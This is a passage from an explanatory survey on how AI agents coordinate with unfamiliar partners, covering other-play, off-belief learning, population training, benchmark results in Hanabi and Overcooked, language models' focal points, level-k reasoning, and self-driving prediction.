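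Other-play assumes that the partner's designer has used it too, and that both designers know the symmetries. In Overcooked, the symmetries depend on the layout of the kitchen, so designers have to find them for each layout. Some private conventions also survive other-play because they don't break any symmetry. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well after the colours have been shuffled.

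*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-round lever game to show that other-play can fail even when every symmetry is known. The players choose between two equivalent levers, see each other's choice, and choose again. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule is optimal under other-play, so agents from one training run may learn to repeat and agents from another may learn to switch. If two such agents are paired and match in the first round, they will fail to match in the second.

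*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) argues that agents need something to coordinate on as well as protection from arbitrary conventions. Its method, MATE, encourages agents to direct their visual attention to the same objects that stand out in a scene. This improved coordination with unknown partners in the paper's experiments, although it presumably helps less when different objects stand out to a partner.

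### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning deals with private codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without affecting the score, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

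Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code. In some runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog, so when agents from different runs are paired, they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. Removing the barrier would earn them 5 every time.

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. A new policy, π₁, learns to choose the best action assuming that π₀ took all the past actions and π₁ will take all the future ones. A random player's choices reveal nothing about what it knows, so the agent uses only the facts that an action made visible. When a Hanabi partner points out a green card, the agent concludes only that the card is green. It still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. In the pet game, Bob would learn nothing from the light, so Alice removes the barrier. If Alice were trained only to do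 her best with a random partner, she would end the game for a reward of 1, since a random Bob would ignore whatever she showed him.

Designers can repeat the procedure, using the policy from the first round as the starting policy for the second. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, so when a partner passes up a promising move, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with a partner that imitates recorded human games.

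| Method | With copies | Cross-play | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score measures how well a team can do without conventions. The 2021 paper proves that each starting policy leads to exactly one resulting policy once the designer has fixed how much randomness to allow. Independent runs should therefore agree, apart from training errors, which is why cross-play scores stay close to self-play scores.

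That guarantee holds only if the developers have agreed on a starting policy, and only in games where players take turns. In a one-step game where both players move at once, such as the lever game, off-belief learning is identical to self-play. Designers can treat one player as moving first, but the order they pick may change the result. The agents also can't establish a new convention partway through a game, as people often do.

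### Training against a varied population

A third approach is to train an agent with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, designers train several self-play teams and save copies at different stages of training, so that the collection includes weak partners as well as strong ones. They then train one agent to do as well as possible on average across the collection.

Training with a population of partners works to the extent that a future partner resembles some member of the population. In the lever game, every self-play partner would pull one of the nine ordinary levers. The odd lever would earn nothing with any of them, so the agent would again settle on one of the nine. Hu and colleagues trained a population in Hanabi in 2020 and also got poor cross-play scores.

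Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that methods based on partner diversity often generalise poorly to new partners. Their method instead blocks off some situations during training, which creates many virtual versions of the task and exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that a single policy that maximises the average score over a population of partners may not adapt well to any particular one, so its method adds inference about the partner during play. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, handle partners that are sometimes out of sight by estimating where the partner is and how it tends to behave. Their agent had the highest average score in all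 three of their benchmarks.

Another option is to generate the partners that the agent most needs to practise with. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring regret, the difference between the score a teammate could reach with its ideal partner and the score it reaches with the agent. It alternates between training a new teammate that makes the agent's regret as large as possible and training the agent with teammates drawn at random from all those generated so far. Keeping the old teammates makes the agent less likely to forget how to work with them.

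A teammate trained to maximise regret can raise it by cooperating only in situations that its ideal partner would reach and ruining the task everywhere else. For example, a robot cook might work well until its partner comes too close and then stop for the rest of the game, after which nobody can learn to cooperate with it. ROTATE therefore measures regret from every situation that comes up in training, and also rewards the teammate if some partner could still do well from there. In a small test game where either player could end play with a loss, teammates trained only on regret from the start of the game were almost certain to end it that way in over a third of situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did.

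ROTATE's agents had the highest average score on five of six tasks when playing with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates per task. The exception was a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone. Five of the six tasks were classic Overcooked layouts, where most failures come from unfamiliar situations. The result is therefore stronger evidence that ROTATE prepares agents for unusual behaviour than that it resolves clashes between conventions.

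Some of those clashes remain however much an agent practices. Suppose two agents have only one chance to pick up two objects, and each must take a different one. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. Any agent that cannot tell in advance which teammate it has must do worse than the ideal partner with at least one of them.

### Teams with several unknown members

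Most of these studies train one agent for one unknown partner. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) considers teams in which a developer controls some members and the rest are unfamiliar agents. In its example, a task needs three robots, and companies A and B can each supply some of them. Company A's robots may work with two unfamiliar robots, one, or none, and have to be ready for each case.

Two-player training doesn't prepare agents for a varying number of strangers. Company A's robots could safely use a private convention among themselves, but only if they knew which teammates shared it. When extended to larger teams, ROTATE matched or outperformed earlier methods, so generating difficult teammates can help in those teams too.

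### Harder tests in Overcooked and Hanabi

Because the original Overcooked tested familiarity more than coordination, Gessler and colleagues built a new version, OvercookedV2. Cooks can see only part of the kitchen, and sometimes only one of them can see which recipe to make. In the "grounded" layouts, that cook can give up some reward to reveal the recipe to the other. In the "test-time" layouts, the cooks have to establish a code during the game, using feedback from successful deliveries. In the "demo" layouts, the cook who knows the recipe has to convey it through the choice of ingredients. The table shows agents' scores with copies of themselves, then their cross-play scores, in the simpler layout of each kind.

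| Method | Grounded | Test-time | Demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Conventions were a real obstacle in the new game, where starting practice from unfamiliar situations still left cross-play scores at −17 in the grounded layout and −55 in the test-time one. The same method had closed most of the gap in the old game.

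In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested agents with human-like partners in Hanabi. They trained the partners to imitate players in 147,621 online games, then improved them through self-play while keeping them close to the human style. The second step helped most in three-player games, where teams of pure imitators scored zero about 71% of the time and teams of improved partners did so 0.27% of the time. Developers who enter the challenge get 3,079 human games to learn from, but no direct access to the test partners' code.

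In two-player games, off-belief learning came first with an average score of 21.04, without using any human data. The human-like partners averaged 22.76 when paired with each other. An agent trained as a best response to a model that imitated the available human games averaged 19.41, followed by fictitious co-play at 14.01, other-play at 13.91 and plain self-play at 10.16. Other-play's median was 19, far above its average, so it often played well but sometimes failed badly. The 144 partners that fictitious co-play trained with evidently did not cover human conventions well enough.

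The challenge also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training for Hanabi. It scored 5.43 in two-player games, and 9.91 when the prompt described the conventions that human players use. In three-player games it had the highest score, 14.62, though the comparison did not include off-belief learning and the model played only 100 games.

### Do language models share conventions?

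Language models might coordinate without joint training because they have learned from much of the same human writing. People often coordinate by choosing a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option that stands out to everyone. For example, many people choose 1, 50 or 100 when asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored each group by the probability that two randomly chosen members picked the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1. If ten players split 6, 3 and 1 among three options, two chosen at random agree with probability 0.4, so the score is 1.2.

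When asked to coordinate, a group of open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer depended more on culture. More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote a long argument and then picked the first option, even though the options were in random order. Asking models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above on both sets, while asking for the answer most salient to humans had little effect.

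*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models adjust their focal points to what a partner knows. Two players each get a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If both know each other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. If neither knows, the unrelated word "bicycle" is the neutral choice.

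The researchers paired each of 14 models with itself in 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models did so in less than half the games when both players knew, and in roughly 20–30% when only one did. When neither knew, most did so in 10–30% of games at best, even when prompted to think about the other player's knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt. The weaker models often treated private knowledge as shared. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model tested, and no model played with a different one, so the test didn't measure whether models from rival companies share focal points.

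Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, paired different models in the cat-and-dog game. Most pairs did far worse than the safe payoff of 5 for removing the barrier. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Each described its reading as the natural or usual one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the barrier, so greater general ability did not ensure better coordination.

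The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise always switched on the light. It did this for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. The models consistently chose the safe 5 once they were all given the same short set of written principles for coordinating with strangers. Developers would have to agree on such principles in advance, much as off-belief learning requires them to agree on a starting policy.

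Newer models do much better when they can write and test a program. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the rules of a game and two hours to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. The agents could test their programs only in self-play. Each model did six independent runs, each with a differently worded prompt. In the three OvercookedV2 layouts in the table above, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134, 172 and 196 in cross-play, and those by GPT-6 Astra scored 137, 155 and 191. The older methods in the table scored at most 46, 6 and 47 in cross-play. Programs by different models also worked well together. Some programs detected during a game that a convention had failed and switched to another.

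In Hanabi, the programs played worse with programs of the same kind but better with a partner that followed human conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested them with the human-like partners from the 2025 challenge and with Will-Hanabi, a bot written by the game's online community.

| Method | With copies | Cross-play | Human-like partners | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
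| Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, given human conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning's near-perfect cross-play did not carry over to a bot with different conventions. A written description of Will-Hanabi's conventions raised Fable's score with that bot by more than 5 points, but slightly lowered its score with the other human-like partners. The last method trained a neural network through self-play while rewarding it for acting like GPT-6 Astra's program, which had followed the written conventions. Paired with Will-Hanabi, the network scored higher than two copies of Will-Hanabi do together (21.05).

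The programs may coordinate partly because the models already knew these games. Both Claude models could name all six OvercookedV2 layouts, though none of the four main models could reconstruct one exactly. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, yet its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play on all six. The coding agents also did well on two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed. Weaker models scored lower. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

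## Reasoning about what the other agent expects

A stranger may be trying to predict us too, so its next move may depend on what it expects us to do. Agents that overlook this can do badly even when they learn from experience. Suppose both vehicles in the narrow street use type-based reasoning, and each starts with even odds that the other is a yielder or an asserter. Both wait at the first meeting. After seeing the other wait, each now thinks there is only a 0.18 probability that the other will go next time, so both go at the second meeting and collide. The collision returns both to even odds, and the cycle repeats. They average −5 per meeting because neither considers that the other might be a learner like itself.

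### Guessing two thirds of the average

Game theorists often use a guessing game to study how players predict each other's predictions. Each player in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33.3. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. A player who reasons k steps ahead guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. As k grows, this guess approaches 0, the number every player picks in the game's Nash equilibrium.

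Level-k models turn this ladder into a theory of behaviour. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random, and a level-k player takes the best response to opponents at level k − 1. A player's level is its depth of reasoning, or how many layers of "what it thinks I think" it works through. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) reports that most people stop at level 1 or 2 and guess between about 22 and 33. If people's guesses average 30, the winning number is 20, so a player who has reasoned all the way to 0 loses.

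It seems odd for a level-3 player to believe that everyone else is at exactly level 2. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The model assumes that a fraction

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

of the population reasons k steps, where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but leaves out its own level and everything above. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 40, so it guesses 26.7.

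| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive-hierarchy model (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| Very high | close to 0 | about 22.3 |

In the cognitive-hierarchy model, even a player that can reason to unlimited depth would not guess 0, because it knows that most other players reason very little.

In the narrow street, a vehicle's choice alternates as its depth of reasoning increases. If a level-0 vehicle goes half the time, a level-1 vehicle waits. A level-2 vehicle expects the other to wait, so it goes, a level-3 vehicle waits, and so on. A level-1 and a level-2 vehicle pass each other, but two level-1 vehicles get stuck and two level-2 vehicles collide. A level-2 vehicle also collides with a level-4 one, although each reasons correctly from its assumption about the other.

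### When the counterpart's beliefs are part of the problem

Level-k models suit a single decision. In longer interactions, the counterpart's beliefs change as it watches us, and our agent has to keep track of them. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed a general way of doing this, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings. It therefore keeps a probability for every possible state and updates these probabilities after each observation. The interactive version adds the counterpart's mind to the state:

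IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1)

Here S is the set of physical states, such as the positions of the vehicles, and M(j, l − 1) is the set of possible models of counterpart j at depth l − 1. Each model usually includes j's beliefs, its payoffs and what it can observe. If j reasons about us, its beliefs cover the physical state and possible models of us at depth l − 2. The nesting ends at depth 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents' actions as noise.

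To update its beliefs, our agent considers every combination of physical state and counterpart model that it thinks is possible. For each one, it solves the counterpart's decision problem to predict what the counterpart would have done. It then works out how the state would have changed, what the counterpart could have observed, and how that would have changed the counterpart's beliefs. Finally, it gives more weight to the combinations that fit its own latest observation.

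Suppose one of the two vehicles that kept colliding now reasons this way and knows that the other is a learner with two types on its list. It predicts that the learner will wait at the first meeting, so it goes and earns 4. The learner then becomes 90% sure that it has met an asserter and keeps waiting. The first vehicle earns 4 at every meeting and the learner earns 2, so both do far better than before. If the first vehicle had waited at the first meeting, the learner would have learned to go. An agent that plans with an interactive POMDP can account for how its actions change what the other agent learns, which an agent that models its counterpart as fixed cannot do. However, if each vehicle assumes the other is a simple learner, both go at the first meeting and collide.

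This reasoning requires exponentially more computation as depth increases. If an agent considers M models of its counterpart and each of those contains M models of the agent, planning at depth l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary decision problems. With ten models per layer, that is about 1,000 problems at depth 3. Each problem also grows with the number of steps planned ahead. With two possible actions and two possible observations, each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so there are 1,024 possible histories over five steps.

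Private observations add to the computation required. If the counterpart sees one of two things at each step and we can't tell which, a single starting belief can turn into 1,024 different beliefs after ten steps. Practical versions therefore stop at one or two layers, keep only a random sample of the possible beliefs, or merge beliefs that lead to the same behaviour.

### Matching the partner's depth

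An agent can avoid much of this work by estimating only how deeply its partner reasons. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that does this. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think and want. In this study, a depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A depth-1 agent predicts what a depth-0 partner would do and chooses an action that fits, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1.

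The adaptive agent simulates three imagined partners, with depths 0, 1 and 2, so it is in effect a type-based reasoner whose types are depths. At every step, the agent uses each imagined partner to predict what the real one will do, and acts on one of these predictions. It then sees what the real partner did and counts an error against every imagined partner whose prediction was wrong. Mu and colleagues tried two rules for choosing a prediction. "Follow the leader" always uses the imagined partner with the fewest errors. "Hedge" multiplies an imagined partner's weight by about 0.37 for each error, then picks a partner at random in proportion to the weights.

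The researchers used four tasks in which both agents share the same goal. In the first, two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. In two grid tasks, each agent must reach its own target without blocking the other, and in the harder one, one agent must first move away from its target to let the other through. The last task is a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. Every agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and each pairing played 30 times. Depths count as matched if they differ by exactly one, because one agent's assumption about the other is then correct.

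| Pairing | Choosing A or B (points, maximum 75) | Easier grid (steps, limit 30) | Harder grid (steps, limit 30) | Kitchen (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched depths | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–51.0 |
| Mismatched depths | 0 | 23.4–30 | 29.9–30 | 83.5–100 |
| Follow the leader with a fixed-depth partner | 70–75 | 5.9–7.8 | 7.0–10.5 | 43.5–52.2 |
| Two follow-the-leader agents | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
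| Two Hedge agents | 68.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

The A-or-B game shows why too much reasoning can hurt as much as too little. Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A depth-0 agent reacts to its partner's last choice by switching to B. A depth-1 agent expects that switch, so it stays with A, and the two earn 5 points in every round. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. If the partner is at depth 0, it switches too, and they choose alike again. The depth-2 agent scores 0 with this partner, as a second depth-0 agent would, while a depth-1 agent scores 75.

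Two follow-the-leader agents fail in this game for a similar reason to the two identical vehicles in the street. They see the same evidence and update their estimates in step, so they keep making the same choice. Agents that use Hedge pick randomly, so one can choose differently from the other.

The contrast between 75 and 0 overstates how much matching matters in general. Mu and colleagues started every run of the A-or-B game with both agents making the same choice, since random first moves would have succeeded about half the time. In a version with three options, any two different choices earned points, and the researchers also made the model's output more random. Mismatched pairs scored between 40.5 and 66 when they could see the partner's last choice. One matched pairing, depth 1 with depth 2, scored 46.5, below four of the five mismatched pairings. Because the researchers changed the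 number of options and the randomness together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

The adaptive agent also worked with partners that were not language models. In the kitchen, it estimated that both a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning were mostly at depth 0. In a round of games between all the kinds of agent, the follow-the-leader version averaged 48.1 steps, which was clearly better than the 56.0 for an agent fixed at depth 1 but barely better than the 49.1 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

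### Two learners predicting each other

If both agents keep learning, neither has a fixed depth of reasoning for the other to discover. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem, which Albrecht and colleagues extended to type-based reasoning, covers this case. It applies to agents that play a known game repeatedly, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose the best response to those beliefs. If each agent's prior gives positive probability to the policies the others follow, their predictions converge on the truth. Their play also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its policy alone.

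The condition on the priors is known as a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the other agents are learning too, even though the probability can be as small as one likes. The two vehicles that kept colliding were both learners, but each had only a yielder and an asserter on its list. If a designer added "a learner with two types on its list" to both lists, each vehicle would become a learner with three types on its list, and the other's list would still not include it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in general terms. Every policy that a designer adds to one agent's list can change that agent's best response, and the new response may be missing from the other's list. The loop ends only when the set of policies already contains the best responses to itself.

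Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example of such a small set for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. An agent's best response to any prior over this set is also in the set, so two such agents end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the designer adds tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response falls outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

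John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that larger sets run into a deeper problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result as four conditions that cannot all hold in certain repeated games:

- Each agent learns to predict the others.
- The set of policies still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two actions.
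- For every policy in the set that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each agent can always find a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies is one of these games. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the matching player's policy is deterministic. Its opponent could work out each of its moves from the history and show the opposite side, so the coins would never match. If the matching player learned to predict this opponent and took the best response, it would start to win. It must therefore fail to do at least one of the two.

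Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each player's payoffs. A rational player randomises only when two actions have the same expected value, and after this change an exact tie has probability zero. Both players therefore act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other in matching pennies, one of them would see a way to win every round and change its behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other and don't reach an equilibrium.

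This is a serious objection for practical agents, which rarely know each other's payoffs exactly. But it applies to games in which the players have to be unpredictable, and many coordination problems don't require that. In the narrow street, one vehicle can always go while the other waits, and small changes to the payoffs would not disturb that arrangement.

### Agents that contain models of themselves

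Leike and colleagues answered the impossibility results with a theoretical device, the reflective oracle. An agent can query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could create a paradox if it queried whether it was more likely to output 1 or 0 and then did the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is false.

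In 2016, Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a set that contains every policy a computer program could follow and the best responses of Bayesian agents with priors over the set. The grain-of-truth condition therefore holds for a very large set of policies. Wyeth and colleagues later found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, and they proved it.

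Neither impossibility result rules out this set. The set violates Nachbar's third condition because some of its randomising policies have no deterministic stand-in. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, but the theory allows only countably many possibilities. The oracle's answers can also make two actions exactly equal in value, which gives agents a reason to randomise.

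The guarantee for Bayesian agents still requires them to know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which they don't. In matching pennies, the matching player repeats heads, heads, tails, while its opponent always shows heads. Both could easily do better, but each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever, so neither ever tries one.

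Agents that explore more can escape such traps. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. The 2016 paper proves that these agents approach a Nash equilibrium even in games they don't know at first, as long as a program can compute the game. However, they sometimes try harmful actions, such as going in the street example, which can cause a collision.

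Agents can reach an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may settle on permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since that is an equilibrium too. Engineers also can't build the oracle exactly. A program can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but it can't compute how close it has come.

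Meulemans and colleagues went further by having the agent predict its own actions as part of the world. Its beliefs can then link its choices to those of other agents that work in a similar way. When it considers cooperating, it treats this as evidence that a similar agent would cooperate. It therefore cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, whereas standard game theory recommends defecting.

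The researchers prove that if the grain-of-truth condition holds for these larger beliefs, the agents' behaviour converges to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are. They also construct an idealised predictor that satisfies the condition while considering every world that a program could generate. The predictor assigns higher probability to simpler worlds. A world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the predictor expects some similarity from the start.

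These results assume unlimited computation and exact Bayesian updating, and even then the agents can fail. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best response to its own beliefs. An agent that treats its actions as evidence can also get stuck in a routine if it believes that departing from it would be a sign that it lives in a bad world.

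Agents gain more from cooperating with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma than in the narrow street. Two copies in the street must choose the same probability of going, q, and each averages 6q − 16q². This average peaks at about 0.56, when q is about 0.19, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary equilibrium. Neither vehicle can work out which of them should go first just from recognising that the other is a copy.

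Meulemans and colleagues suggest that practical systems use a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. Such a network can make predictions without working through an endless chain of "I think that it thinks". Explicit reasoning about another agent's reasoning would then add computation but no new information, though it could still improve an imperfect network's predictions. Training networks to predict reliably in a changing world remains an open problem.

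### What language models assume from a label

A language-model agent often starts with no record of its counterpart, only a line of text saying whether it is a person or an AI. Kim tested how much this label matters by giving the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In three separate prompts, Kim told each model that the other players were humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 answers. The models faced no actual opponents and got no feedback. The table shows some of the median guesses.

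| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classified 21 models as self-aware because they guessed lower against AI models than against humans, and no higher against models like themselves than against other AI models. Twelve of the 21 had a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI opponent. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as the most rational, followed by other AI models and then humans.

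The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. Kim reports that all 21 models guessed lower against AI models than against humans, but a model had to do that to be among the 21. Of all 28 models tested, 23 guessed significantly lower against AI models, which is still a strong effect. The supposed preference for "models like you" is much smaller. The median gap was zero, and the average gap among the 21 was 1.15 points. That average could not have been negative, because Kim excluded models whose median guess went up. The selection rule did not use average guesses, and these fell slightly for 20 of the 21, so the phrase may have some effect.

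A low guess also doesn't require self-awareness. A model might have learned from its training data that computers play logically, or might react to the words "AI models". Kim argues that the extra drop for "like you" makes a reaction to surface wording less likely, but acknowledges that the experiment used one game and one set of prompts.

The label also did not make the guesses accurate. The mean guess against other AI models was about 8.6 across all 28 models. If these models had played one another, the winning number would have been about 5.8, and a guess of 0 would have lost to a guess of 5. The twelve models that guessed 0 overestimated how deeply the other models would reason. Their guesses of around 20 against humans were sensible.

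Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether a label changes how much models cooperate. In each of 20 rounds, two models receive 10 points each and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it earns the most by keeping everything. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

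The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself. They also told it to put collective welfare first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave it neither instruction, and ran 100 games for every combination. In a second study, they reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name in every round, and stopped asking for reasoning before each move. The table gives the average change in contributions per round when a model was told it was playing itself.

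| Model | Both told to be collective: first study | Second study | Both told to be selfish: first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the label made collective pairs less generous and selfish pairs more generous. With new wording and fewer reminders, the effect mostly shrank to less than a point and sometimes reversed. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its opponent, and took the repetition as a sign that it should compete.

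A third study put four real copies of the same model in one game. When told that the others were copies, a collective Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more per round, although it had given less in both earlier studies. A selfish Qwen3 also gave as much as 2.5 points more, a selfish Llama 4 gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The group size had also changed, so the reversal may have nothing to do with the claim being true this time.

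Long and Teplica conclude that telling a model it faces itself can change its behaviour, but they don't know why. Some models wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities, which would fit Kim's explanation. But that belief doesn't determine what a model should do, because it may expect a copy either to return its cooperation or to exploit it. The effect of rewording also weakens Kim's finding about "models like you", which is based on a single phrase and a much smaller gap.

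In 2026 experiments, the newer models that Kundu and colleagues tested also differed in how they reacted to stated similarity, and GPT-5.2 coordinated worse in Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game when told that its partner was a copy. An agent that receives such a label still has to learn how its particular counterpart responds to it. It also has to consider that the label may be false, since Long and Teplica changed some models' contributions by up to four points per round just by using a false name.

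## How self-driving cars predict each other

A self-driving car can't determine how deeply the driver ahead is reasoning and has little time to simulate that driver's beliefs, so developers have mostly relied on recordings. They collect the paths of huge numbers of road users and train a model to predict how such paths continue, which is policy reconstruction.

### From recordings to a plan

The software usually runs in sequence. Cameras, radar and laser scanners detect nearby road users, and a prediction model uses their recent movements to generate a set of possible future paths, each with a probability. A planner then searches for a path that makes progress along the route without coming too close to the likely paths of others, and a controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

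In some newer systems, called end-to-end, a single network turns sensor data into a planned path, and there may be no separate forecast for engineers to check. Researchers can look for a forecast inside the network with a probe, a small model trained to extract specific information from the network's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probing to link errors in a driving model's internal predictions to its planning.

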